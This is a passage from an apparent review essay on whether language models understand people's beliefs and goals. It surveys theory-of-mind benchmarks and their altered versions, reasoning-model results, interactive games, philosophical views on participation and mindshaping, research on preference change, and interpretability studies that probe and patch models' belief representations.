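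Whoever is right about that, Searle's argument cannot settle whether language models understand people's goals better or worse than other programs do. It applies equally to every program, including a flawless inverse planner, so no test result could count for or against it. It also does not specify what the rules contain. One rule book might have only labels, listing common stories with stock answers. Another might have a causal model, which represents that the man wanted a decent meal and believed he would not get one, and it might follow from its rules that he would have stayed if the cook had apologised and brought another meal. Searle could follow either book without understanding anything. Researchers who test language models want to know which of the two the models resemble.

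### Matching behaviour and matching computation

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that people who disagree about whether language models have theory of mind are often asking different questions. They compare the disagreement to asking whether a machine has learned to multiply. One could check whether it gives the same products as a person, or whether it uses the same procedure. A machine with a long enough table of answers would pass only the first check. Similarly, a language model might give the same answers as people about what others believe and want, or it might reach them by the same computation. Someone who attributes theory of mind to a model may mean either of these, or more specifically that the model does something like inverse planning.

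Hu and colleagues think this explains much of the conflicting evidence. Most positive results show that models match people's behaviour on standard tasks, while most negative results come from tasks altered to test whether the models' computation differs from people's. Both sets of results can be correct. Hu and colleagues think tests should aim at the computation, because nobody could list all the behaviour that theory of mind makes possible.

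Hu and colleagues give several ways in which a model could be right for the wrong reasons. Suppose Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is out. A model may correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually in kitchens. Companies may also retrain their models on the questions they got wrong, which Hu and colleagues call "training away". This raises the score without changing the model's procedure, like adding entries to a multiplication table.

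However, a system doesn't have to use the same computation as people to do more than match patterns. It could represent beliefs and desires as causes of action and still compute with them in a way that no human brain does. People may also rely partly on patterns in language. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* describes a way to check this. Researchers take the probabilities that a language model assigns to the possible endings of a false-belief story and see how well they predict people's answers. If they predicted the answers completely, exposure to language might be enough to produce theory of mind in people too. According to Hu and colleagues, GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, did poorly at matching or explaining what people did. This suggests that people use more than the patterns GPT-3 had learned, though a better model might account for more of what they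 do.

### False-belief stories and their altered versions

Early work on language models relied on static tests, in which the system answers questions about people in a fixed story but does not interact with them. Michal Kosinski tested 11 models on 40 false-belief tasks. An assistant who did not know his hypothesis wrote new tasks so that the models could not recall the answers. GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children. Kosinski concluded that either language models had developed theory of mind without anyone intending it, or the classic tasks do not measure it.

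In one test story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside it. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she would believe the bag held chocolate. In 2023, Ullman changed the story so that the bag was transparent. Sam could now see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would believe the label. Ullman found similar failures with other small changes, and took them as evidence that the model had never understood why Sam was mistaken in the original.

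One good reply is that people also do worse on altered stories, as Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) found in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, though Hu and colleagues note that the models did significantly worse. The other is that the models' mistake may be about bags rather than minds. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2025 study by Pi and colleagues, who found that many of the errors disappeared when the story spelled out what transparency implied for Sam. This is only a partial defence of the models. GPT-3.5 could presumably have explained what "transparent" means, so it failed to apply this to what Sam would see and therefore believe. A causal model of a mind has to include that step, because beliefs come largely from what people perceive.

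Strachan and colleagues also gave models and people a wider set of standard tests. *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT* summarises the results. Both models and people answered nearly all the false-belief questions correctly, and GPT-4 beat people at recognising irony. GPT-4 struggled to detect a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it, while the weaker Llama 2 did at least as well as people. But Llama 2 may have succeeded only because it tended to attribute ignorance to everyone. The speaker in a faux pas is always ignorant, so a model with this tendency gets the right answer without considering the particular speaker.

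*Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) then automated the search for failures with a program that builds stories out of simple actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone a secret. The program records what each character knows, so the correct answers do not depend on a language model. After every few actions, it tests the target model on the story so far, and it extends the stories on which the model does badly. In the hardest sets, GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general model, answered 9% of questions correctly, and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B answered none. A human annotator agreed with the program's answers on 99 of 100 sampled questions, so the low scores were not merely the result of confusing stories.

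These figures come from the hardest stories the search found. On a broader sample of stories found by the same method, GPT-4o scored 61% and Llama 57%. Both models also did worse on questions that every character would answer the same way, such as where somebody is now, than on questions whose answer depended on which character was asked. GPT-4o scored 37% on the first kind and 58% on the second. Many of its failures were therefore failures to keep track of events, which would also cause a system that modelled minds well to answer wrongly.

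Sclar and colleagues suggest why training on ordinary text might not teach a system to model minds. In at least 78% of the simple stories they generated at random, all the characters had the same beliefs, so a system could answer every question about those stories without distinguishing one mind from another. Training a small Llama model on stories that did require the distinction raised its score on an older test from 68% to 95%. A critic could dismiss this gain as an effect of the training, although the model also handled stories with more people and events than those it had trained on.

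### Where newer models stand

The models in those studies are now old. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the leading models match people on many theory-of-mind tests but still falter when the format changes slightly. Many of these leading models are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem in writing before answering.

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on seven of Ullman's alterations, two for each, in case models had already trained on his. With reasoning switched on, Anthropic's Claude got full marks on five of the seven kinds, and other reasoning models passed most of those five. But no model got any credit on one of the remaining kinds, and only GPT-5 got partial credit on the other. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin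 moves it to a suitcase. The flower is in plain view, so Adu can find it by looking around when he gets back. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and predicted that he would look on the chest.

Claude may have recognised the outline of a famous experiment and supplied the famous answer. De Haan and colleagues instead suspect that the models cannot picture the scene, and that the change is obvious only to someone who can. A single mistake is not enough to tell which explanation is right, because a system that knew only the outline would make it, and so would one that reasoned well about beliefs but badly about flowers and suitcases.

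A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives clearer evidence that a model relied on remembered results. In the test scenario, Alice leaves her violin in the blue one of four containers, and her sister moves it to the red one. People put the probability that Alice would look in the blue container at 59% to 71%, depending on the version. GPT-5 was asked to predict people's responses, and it predicted 80% to 85%. About half of its written reasoning cited research findings, such as that 80% to 90% of people choose the original container. Those studies typically used two containers, not four. Only 15% to 21% of its reasoning mentioned that people's own knowledge of where the violin is interferes with their judgement of where Alice will look, which the researchers considered the real cause.

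The format of a test can also encourage shortcuts. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared five reasoning models with four ordinary ones on three multiple-choice tests. The reasoning models had no consistent advantage. On Hi-ToM, which tests reasoning about what one character thinks another thinks, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.549, while its ordinary counterpart DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.694. Making OpenAI's o3 reason for longer lowered its score on the same test from 0.838 to 0.693. Gong and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that the models often looked for a justification for each option instead of working out an answer from the story.

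Gong and colleagues then removed the answer options from Hi-ToM. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 0.549 to 0.691, and that of a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 0.481 to 0.629. With its reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B fell from 0.557 to 0.510. They conclude that the options lead reasoning models to match when they should deduce. This is limited support for the pattern-matching view, because reasoning models that could only match options should have scored lower without them. Their scores rose, so they had a better procedure available and the options interfered with it.

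*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports faults in Hi-ToM itself. The test contains two copies of each of its 600 questions, and for 138 of them the two copies have different official answers. This makes the scores hard to interpret, although wrong official answers alone probably do not explain a gain of 14 percentage points on the same questions. Many of the questions are also easier than they look. Suppose a question asks where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched the cake's last move together, a reader who knows about that move can answer without separating their beliefs. *Beyond Belief Nesting* counts how many different events a reader needs to settle every layer of such a question. Only 2.5% of Hi-ToM's four-layer questions need four events. In 85% of the four-layer questions, the right answer matches the answer to a simpler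 question or the object's real location.

You et al. wrote a test in which every layer depends on a different event, and tried it on models from 2026. When the models answered directly, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 92% with one layer and 32.5% with four, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 69.5% to 16%. When four leading models were allowed to reason first, they averaged 60.5% on four-layer questions. People got 6.7% of the four-layer questions right, compared with 41.7% of control questions that allowed a shortcut. The human study used only three stories, which participants could not reread, so it would be unfair to say that the models beat people. But people have a model of other minds despite these low scores, so a low score on such questions does not show that an AI system lacks one.

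In a study by You and colleagues, the models wrote down only who saw each event and who knew that they had seen it, and a conventional program worked out the rest. With reasoning switched on, this raised accuracy on four-layer questions from 60.5% to 83.2%. The models could therefore extract much of the information needed to model the characters' beliefs, but often made mistakes when they had to combine it. Their answers alone cannot show whether they hold this information in an organised form internally.

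Games are another way to limit what a model can gain from remembering famous stories. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had 2,099 AI agents and 251 people play one of two games against computer opponents. In the first game, the player is an employee who chooses in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while the employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer adapts to what the player seems to expect, so a player with a fixed habit does badly. People earned an average of 0.545 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-5 earned 0.533, which was not significantly different. The older GPT-4.1 shirked in about 95% of rounds and earned 0.371. When told to predict the employer's move before choosing its own, it earned 0.556.

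The second game was rock-paper-scissors with letters in place of the move names, played against opponents that reasoned zero, one or two steps ahead. GPT-5 earned more than people did against all three types. It did better as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse.

Sohail and colleagues also tried to infer the computation behind the choices by fitting different models of a player to them. In the first game, the model that best fitted both people and GPT-5 describes a player who anticipates how their own moves will influence the opponent. In the second game, different models fitted people and GPT-5 best. This evidence is indirect, since a different process could produce similar choices. The fit was also imperfect. In simulations of the first game, the best-fitting model switched between working and shirking in 43% of rounds, while GPT-5 had switched in 53%.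 Because the opponents were programs with fixed rules and known rewards, the players had to predict moves but never had to work out the opponents' goals.

The view that language models only match patterns is hard to defend as a general claim about the models of 2025 and 2026. Good evidence supports a narrower claim, that they often take a shortcut when one is available, even when they could have done better without it.

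### The same action for different reasons

The case of the perverse planner showed that a system could predict people's behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about their goals. The same problem arises with ordinary people. *What People Almost Did* (Kim and Boggust, 2026) describes two teenagers who do not post on social media. One writes a post about a bad day, worries that two of her friends will pass it on, and deletes it. The other never thinks of posting. An AI system that simulates teenagers, as some researchers now use language models to do, would be right about both if it predicted that neither would post. But if the platform let them choose a smaller audience, the first might post and the second would not. Only someone who knew their reasons could predict that difference.

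Kim and Boggust describe a similar problem in public health. One pregnant woman misses an automated health call because she shares a phone with her household, and another ignores it because she distrusts the caller. The first needs a different way to receive the message, and the second needs a reason to trust it. Even if a simulation correctly predicted both missed calls, a health service would not know from that what to do for either woman.

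Observation can settle these cases, unlike that of the perverse planner, because a change of audience or a new phone would soon distinguish the possible explanations. A researcher can also ask people for their reasons and compare these with the reasons a model gives, as Kim and Boggust recommend. They caution that people have only partial access to their own reasons, and that a model can produce a fluent explanation that had no influence on its answer.

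In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, Pandey and Jajoo (2026) asked 94 women in India to read about three sunscreens, rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy each one, and explain why. Language models that were not given the ratings sorted the explanations into reasons for and against, such as price or trust in the product's claims. A statistical model using only information about the women and the products predicted the ratings with an average error of 0.86 points. Adding the women's reasons reduced the error to 0.63.

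A language model then guessed the reasons from the descriptions of each woman and the product. On 30 difficult cases, the average error was 1.28 points with the women's own reasons, 1.76 with no reasons, 1.85 with reasons shuffled between respondents and 2.28 with the language model's guesses. The model's most common mistake was to repeat the product's selling points. For example, one woman doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her skin, but an AI simulation might treat them as something she liked.

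The study is small and covers a single product. The women also gave their reasons after their ratings, so they may partly have been justifying the ratings, which would make their reasons look more predictive than they were. That would not explain why the guesses did worse than other women's reasons. A company that relied on the guesses might correctly predict that the woman would not buy the sunscreen, and then try to persuade her by advertising its plant extracts more prominently.

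## The view that goals are understood only by taking part

The women who rated the sunscreens gave their reasons afterwards, and some may have worked them out only when the researchers asked. If so, a model that failed to predict those reasons did not miss anything already in the women's minds. The working-model and pattern-matching views both assume that a person has a goal, and differ on how AI systems find it. The participation view is that people form their goals partly by dealing with one another, and that nobody can understand those goals without taking part. There is good evidence that people form goals together, but it is much harder to show that only a participant can understand them.

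### Making sense of things together

De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007), in *Participatory Sense-Making*, criticise psychologists for taking a "Rear Window approach" to social life. In Hitchcock's film, a man confined to his flat watches his neighbours to work out what they are doing, whereas most people learn about their neighbours by talking to them.

De Jaegher and Di Paolo start from sense-making, their name for the way a living thing finds its surroundings significant because it has to keep itself going. It does this by acting, so a person who squeezes a sponge finds it soft, while an ant walking on it finds solid ground. In participatory sense-making, people coordinate their actions so that each affects what the other makes of the situation, and they may reach meanings that neither would have reached alone. For example, a player in charades has to mime "window". He draws a square in the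 air and pulls it open towards himself, and his team guess a cupboard and then a wardrobe. He tries again, pushing outwards and leaning forward to look around, and they guess correctly. He could hardly have planned the final gesture, because it responds to their wrong guesses.

An encounter can continue even when everyone in it wants it to end. Two people meet in a narrow corridor and step aside to let each other pass, but they choose the same side. Both then step to the other side, and they stay face to face because each is trying to get past. An observer who watched only one of them, a woman, and used inverse planning to infer her goal from her movements might well conclude that she wanted to block somebody's path.

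Another of De Jaegher and Di Paolo's examples is less convincing. A woman on a video call says that a presentation was pretty good. Because the line is slow, she hears a pause. She expects disagreement and adds that it was good "if you're into that kind of work". Her listener replies that someone has to do it. De Jaegher and Di Paolo conclude that the pause helped to create the meaning, and that the listener, who may have shared her enthusiasm, now holds a more moderate view. But the exchange only shows a change in what people said, and the listener may still think the presentation was excellent and be going along with her.

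A 1985 study by Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen also provides experimental evidence. Babies interacted happily with their mothers over a live video link, but became upset when the link switched to a recording of their mothers from earlier in the same session. The mothers' faces were just as expressive in the recording, but the mothers were no longer responding to the babies.

An experiment by Malika Auvray and colleagues tested a minimal form of interaction. Two blindfolded people each move a cursor left and right along a line that loops round on itself, and feel a touch whenever the cursor meets something. The cursor can meet a fixed object, the partner's cursor, or a lure that follows the partner's cursor at a constant distance and so moves in exactly the same way. People click when they think they have found their partner. About two-thirds of the clicks landed on the partner and under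 a quarter on the lure, although on each contact people were about as likely to click on one as on the other. They succeeded because of how they interacted. People who touch something tend to move back and forth over it. When two partners touch each other, both do this, so they stay together. When one of them finds the lure, the other feels nothing and moves away, and the lure moves away too.

Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami (2014), in *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans*, ran a similar experiment and concluded that interaction can itself be part of detecting another agent. The results are good evidence that two people can together solve a social problem that neither solves alone. But the players only had to find out that somebody was there, and both had the same goal throughout.

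The philosopher Shaun Gallagher argued for a related position in 2001. He holds that people usually do not need to infer what others feel or intend, because they see it in faces, gestures and movements, much as someone looking at her own car sees her car, not a red mass she has to interpret. Overgaard and Michael (2015), in *The Interactive Turn in Social Cognition Research*, reply that leading defenders of theory-theory and simulation theory accept this for at least some mental states. Seeing what someone feels also does not require taking part, since a passer-by can see that a stranger across the street is angry.

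### Mindshaping

Mindshaping takes a lifetime, whereas participatory sense-making happens within a single encounter. *What Is Mindshaping?* (Zawidzki, 2026) begins with the fact that people cooperate with strangers on long, complicated projects far better than any other primate. The usual explanation is that people are good at reading minds. Zawidzki doubts that anyone could be good enough, because what a person does depends on a whole network of beliefs and desires, and any behaviour fits endlessly many combinations of them. For example, the same sight may frighten one person and leave another indifferent, depending on what each knows about it.

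His solution is that people make one another easier to interpret. Through imitation, teaching, social norms and the stories they tell about themselves, they come to treat the same facts as relevant and want the same outcomes, so an observer can ignore most of the possible combinations. This would also explain why the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann found indispensable work so well among people who grew up together. Parents, teachers and friends have spent years shaping these people in ways that make the assumptions roughly true.

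In *Mind-making practices*, McGeer (2015) compares everyday psychology to chess. A skilled player can see what her opponent is trying to do because both have trained themselves to play by the same rules and strategies. If he moves a bishop like a knight, she tells him he has made a mistake rather than revising her theory of how he moves bishops. People treat one another's beliefs and desires similarly. They ask how anybody could want such a thing, expect an explanation or an excuse, and sometimes demand a change.

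If McGeer is right, people should understand others better when they share norms. She points to the difficulty of reading gestures in an unfamiliar culture, and to autism, where non-autistic people have as much trouble understanding autistic people as the other way round. She thinks this symmetry is hard to explain if non-autistic people have a good general method for working out what is in someone's mind. The symmetry is weaker evidence against simulation theory, which already predicts that people will struggle to model minds unlike their own.

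On McGeer's account, a value is a desire that a person thinks they ought to have and tries to live by, even when another desire is stronger. When the man who means to sleep stays up watching videos, a record of his bedtimes shows only which desire he usually acts on. His values are more likely to show when a friend teases him about staying up. He may make excuses and leave his phone in the kitchen the next night, or he may say that he likes his evenings as they are.

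McGeer also thinks that people are often deciding what they want when they report it. When a friend asks someone whether she feels like going to the cinema, she thinks about the film and makes up her mind. Her answer has authority because she made the decision, and her friend can now hold her to it.

The main difficulty for mindshaping, which Zawidzki acknowledges, is explaining how it could start. A father who corrects his daughter's attempt to tie a shoelace seems to need some idea of what she was trying to do. Imitation and praise can perhaps begin with behaviour alone, but if shaping minds depends on reading them from the start, the two abilities probably developed together.

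### How goals change

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes that AI developers should govern how their systems influence people's preferences, and reviews several decades of research on how preferences change. One well-supported finding is that people often keep a goal while replacing the actions that serve it, as Jenny did when her pencil broke and she reached for a pen to finish her letter. Preferences can also reverse just because time passes, since people give extra weight to whatever is immediate. The man with the videos may truly prefer an early night when he thinks about it at lunch, but truly want another episode by eleven.

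Choosing something can make a person like it more. In Jack Brehm's 1956 experiment, 225 women rated eight household products on an eight-point scale, chose one of two to take home, and rated the products again. The gap between the chosen and the rejected product widened by an average of 0.85 points when their first ratings had been similar, and by 0.37 when one had been rated much higher. Women who received a product as a gift did not change their rating of it.

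Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that this design can produce a wider gap even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a woman rates a toaster and a lamp 5 points each, but ratings are imprecise and her true preferences are 5.5 for the toaster and 4.5 for the lamp. She will probably choose the toaster, and her second ratings will on average be 5.5 and 4.5. The gap has grown by a point although her preferences stayed the same. To measure this effect, researchers ask people to rate everything twice before they choose. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, a methodological review, warns that many older results could come from this flaw alone. *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory* describes experiments that used the control. The gap widened even when people had not yet chosen, as Chen and Risen predicted, but there was also a real change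 after choosing, closely related to whether people remembered their choice. So the effect exists but is smaller than the early studies suggested. According to Kanwal and Tran, it occurs most often when the initial preference is weak or uncertain.

A question can also produce a preference. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked 173 students to choose between pairs of bets. In a typical pair, one bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average, the bets were worth almost the same:

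0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95

0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

Later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these students, 127 (73%) asked more for the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. Choosing seems to draw attention to the chance of winning, and pricing to the size of the prize. If the students had already ranked the bets, both questions should have revealed the same ranking. There may have been no fact about which bet they preferred until somebody asked in a particular way. But few people care much about such gambles, and a lifelong tea drinker will presumably say they prefer tea however the question is worded.

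Some goals form only as people act. The philosopher John Dewey called them "ends-in-view", provisional aims that people adjust as they see how things turn out. A friend who has made dough may not decide to bake a pie until she finds apples. A program that watches her before then and gives apple pie a probability of 60% could be making a good forecast, but it would be wrong to treat the pie as her present goal.

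Agnes Callard describes a slower kind of change in her 2018 book *Aspiration*. A student who takes a music course in order to appreciate classical music cannot yet say what is valuable about it, because that is what she hopes to learn. She may also keep going for lesser reasons, such as a good grade. An observer would be wrong to conclude either that she wants only the grade or that she already loves music, because she is trying to acquire a value she only partly grasps.

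### What taking part adds

If interaction partly forms a person's goal, an observer who treats that goal as a fixed, hidden fact is modelling the wrong thing. In the earlier example of an assistance game, a robot was 88% sure that a woman wanted door A, so it stopped to ask her. Asking made sense because she already had a preference, which her answer would reveal. But if she has not thought about the doors, the 88% is not the probability that she wants A, because she does not yet want either. "Shall I open A?" might lead her to choose A, while "Would B be better?" might lead her to choose B, so the robot needs to model how its question will affect her choice.

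This is a strong argument against models in which goals never change, but it does not show that the observer has to take part. An observer who watched both people in the narrow corridor would see that neither was trying to block the other, and someone watching charades on television can guess the word before the team does. Lichtenstein and Slovic had predicted that the students would reverse their preferences, because they had a theory of how choices and prices direct attention. A colleague who had only read the questionnaire could have used that theory to make the same prediction. A causal model can therefore include the process that creates a preference, and the working-model view is compatible with most of the psychology of changing goals.

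Critics can add that interaction merely supplies better evidence, since people who talk to each other can ask questions, test guesses and correct misunderstandings, which a silent observer cannot do. Defenders of the participation view answer that interaction does more than this. De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher (2010), in *Can social interaction constitute social cognition?*, distinguish three roles that interaction might play. It is a contextual factor if variations in it affect understanding, an enabling condition if understanding could not occur without it, and constitutive if it is part of the process that produces understanding. They argue that interaction sometimes replaces mechanisms inside the individual, as it apparently did for the players who could not tell their partner from the lure.

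Herschbach, in *On the role of social interaction in social cognition*, objects that these categories are not clearly distinct. Schönherr (2016) rejects the constitutive claim and argues that people do attribute beliefs and desires to each other while they interact. Interaction can also help constitute a shared goal without constituting everyone's understanding of it. Suppose a couple with no holiday plans talk for an hour and agree to go to the coast. Their conversation is part of what makes this their shared goal, because without it they would have no agreement. But a daughter who overhears them from the next room may understand what they want and why as well as they do.

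The enabling claim is more plausible. De Jaegher and Di Paolo hold that people can understand others by observing them only because they have first dealt with others face to face. The daughter can follow her parents' conversation partly because she has had thousands of her own. Children may well learn this way, but that does not rule out acquiring the same ability in another way, such as from an enormous number of other people's conversations.

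The daughter cannot hold her parents to the plan in the way they can hold each other to it. McGeer would regard this ability as central to how people deal with one another's minds. It gives participants a standing that an observer lacks, but it is less clear whether it also gives them a better understanding.

### Whether an AI takes part

De Jaegher and Di Paolo define a social interaction as requiring at least two autonomous agents who regulate their dealings with each other and remain autonomous throughout. They define an autonomous system as a network of processes that depend on one another and would run down without the network, as the processes of a living body would. A language model does not keep itself going in this way, and nothing in a conversation matters to its survival as food matters to an animal's. If only one party is autonomous, they say, the other becomes "a tool, an object,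 or a problem" for it.

De Jaegher and Di Paolo also recognise several kinds of autonomy, including a person's role in the interaction itself, and a chatbot has a better claim to this kind. It can ask what the user means, suggest a different topic or refuse a request, and each of these changes what the user does next. Unlike the recording that upset the babies, it responds to what its partner has just done. They compare a dancer who gives up all autonomy to a doll carried around the dance floor. A chatbot that agreed with everything would be much like the doll, unlike one that sometimes objected.

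Mindshaping suggests judging understanding instead by whether the user and the AI can hold each other to norms. When a user points out that a chatbot has contradicted itself, it will often correct the mistake, but it may repeat it the next day if it keeps no memory of the conversation. People usually care when they break their word, but it is unclear whether a chatbot has anything at stake.

Davis (2026), in *Interaction-Centered Intelligence*, argues that researchers should study people and AI systems as participants in a joint process instead of judging the AI's output alone. Davis had already helped build a system that draws with its user on a shared canvas. In *AI Drawing Partner* (Davis and Rafner, 2025), an expert artist used it to make five abstract and five representational drawings, and the patterns of interaction differed significantly between the two kinds. Davis and Rafner write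 that in systems like this "meaning and goals emerge dynamically". This will probably seem plausible to artists who have let an unexpected line change a picture, but the study had only one artist, and the system recorded the artist's actions but not the artist's goals.

An AI system can influence a person without being a participant in any demanding sense. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* (2026) reports research in which AI writing suggestions nudged people's views even when people ignored the suggestions. The wording of a questionnaire can have a similar effect, though a questionnaire is not a partner. Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026), in *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks*, point out that language models also adapt to the user and make the exchange feel reciprocal, which earlier media did not. Chatbots probably fall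 somewhere between a questionnaire and a conversation partner. A system that affects what its user wants needs to take that effect into account to understand the user's goals.

### What the three views predict

If the working-model view is right, a system that understands people has internal states that represent their beliefs and desires, and its answers depend on those states. Changing the state that represents Sally's belief should then change the system's prediction of where she will look, but not its unrelated answers. If the pattern-matching view is right, researchers will mostly find links between particular wordings and particular answers, and these links will fail when the wording changes. The participation view makes the weakest prediction about what researchers will find inside the system. Its defenders do not expect to find all of social understanding inside one participant, so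 even a clear internal representation of Sally's belief would not convince them that the system understands the people it deals with.

Interactive tests should separate the views more sharply. On the working-model view, a system that does well in static tests should also do well in interaction, because a good causal model of someone should help in dealing with them, unless the system fails to use that model. On the pattern-matching view, performance should drop when a partner behaves in ways that are rare in the training data. On the participation view, static scores, whether high or low, should be a poor guide to performance in interaction, and a system might cooperate well with people whose beliefs it could not describe.

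Success in interaction would still not settle whether a system understands its partner's goals. Van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025), in *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, give the example of a worker who opens a window when a colleague asks, and only then notices that the colleague was sitting closer to it. Until then, the worker had acted from habit, without thinking about the colleague's reasons. They also describe a program that learned the negotiation game Coloured Trails from records of human play and did about as well as an earlier program that explicitly modelled its opponents' minds. An interactive test therefore needs partners who do something that habit cannot handle.

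When a user's goal changes, a system that only matches patterns would probably keep serving the goal the user stated first, or the one people in that situation usually have. A system with a good causal model would probably detect when the reason for a goal no longer applies, and predict how its own questions will affect what the user wants. On the participation view, a system that helped a user form a goal will understand it better than one that did not.

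Researchers could test this by letting one copy of a language model talk to a user who is planning a holiday and giving a second copy only the transcript. Both would predict what the user would do if, say, the hotel were full. The copies would have seen the same words, so they would differ only in that the first had chosen half of them. If the second copy predicted equally well, taking part would have added nothing beyond the evidence in the transcript.

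## What happens inside language models when they track a belief

If a developer has released a language model's weights, researchers can record and change any number the model computes. They can therefore look directly for the internal states that the working-model view predicts.

### Reading and changing a model's activity

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. Each list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it. Most layers contain attention heads, small components that bring in information from earlier tokens. If "mud" and "fish" come before "bank", for example, attention heads can add the information that this bank is beside a river. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to compute a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

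Researchers can use probing to find out what this activity represents. They run many labelled texts through the model, record the activity, and train a simple classifier, the probe, to recover the labels from the activity alone. If the probe works on new texts, the activity contains the information, but the model may not use it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a sceptic's comparison with a climate simulation. A classifier could find jet streams in the simulation's numbers even though no variable in the program stands for a jet stream.

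Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information. Researchers run one prompt and record the activity of one component. They run a second prompt, replace that component's activity with the recording, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the component carries something the answer depends on. A related method, steering, pushes the activity in a chosen direction instead of replacing it.

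Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used patching on Meta's Llama-3-70B. In one story, Bob fills a container with beer, Carla fills another with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes hers contains. In a second story, Carla comes first and her drink is tea. The researchers copied the activity at the final token from the second story into the first. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer from coffee to tea, so the activity there already contained the answer. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to beer, which is wrong in both stories. At that stage the activity seems to mean something like "the drink mentioned first", which is tea in the second story and beer in the first, so the model works out which drink to retrieve before retrieving it.

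A program could do all this by keeping a list of who filled what, without representing beliefs. Another of their experiments comes closer to testing whether the model represents beliefs. When asked what Bob thinks is in Carla's container, the model should answer "unknown" unless the story says that he can see what she does. Prakash and colleagues took the model's internal activity from a sentence saying that he could see her and copied it into a story saying that he could not. The model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. The model therefore represented who could see whom, and its answer depended on this. GPT-3.5 missed this step when the popcorn bag became transparent. The researchers used only stories that the model already answered correctly, so their results don't explain its mistakes.

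### The character's belief and the reader's

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, searched Mistral-7B, a small model, for representations of both the character's and the reader's view of a false-belief story. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while she is busy. Probes on many attention heads could predict whether "the pitcher contains almond milk" was true. Only a small group of heads in the middle layers also let probes predict whether Noor would think it true, with over 80% accuracy.

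Zhu and colleagues then steered the model towards treating the character's belief as true and the reader's as false. Its accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 33% to 66%, while steering it in a random direction left accuracy at 33%. Accuracy fell from 95% to 85% on stories where the character saw the swap, but the share of stories that the model got right in both versions rose from 31% to 58%. In a second small model, DeepSeek-7B, false-belief accuracy rose from 47% to 74%, but the share right in both versions rose only from 37% to 38%. The steering had probably just made that model more likely to answer as if the character were mistaken.

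The direction that Zhu and colleagues found using questions about beliefs also helped Mistral answer questions about actions, raising its false-belief accuracy on them from 30% to 40%. This is modest evidence that the model used one representation of the belief for both kinds of question. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, such representations become more reliable in larger models and after training to follow instructions. But representations of other people's beliefs, like the models' answers, shift with changes in wording that should make no difference, while representations of the reader's view stay fairly stable.

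### Beliefs, photographs and Python

A model could represent Noor's belief with mechanisms for modelling minds, or with mechanisms for anything that can go out of date. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) tried to find out which kind models use. They studied Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and ran some of the same tests on Google's Gemma-2-27B.

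In one story, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives on. Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane. Alice would look for the truck on Elm Avenue if she missed the move, and on Juniper Lane if she saw it happen. In the matching photograph story, somebody photographs the truck before or after the move, and the question is where the truck is in the photograph. The third kind of prompt is a few lines of code. In Python, `b = a.copy()` makes a separate list that keeps its old contents when `a` changes, whereas `b = a` gives the same list a second name, so `b` changes too. An outdated belief, an old photograph and a copied list all preserve how something used to be.

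The design uses two prompts with the same right answer. In the first, the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane and Alice misses it, so she would go to Elm Avenue. In the second, the truck moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue and she sees it, so she would also go to Elm Avenue. If an attention head signals that Alice's belief is out of date, copying its activity from the first prompt into the second should push the answer towards Juniper Lane, the truck's old location in the second prompt. A head that only carried the words "Elm Avenue" could not have this effect.

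Sahin and colleagues patched every head in turn, 1,920 in Qwen and 1,472 in Gemma, and measured its effect on the logits:

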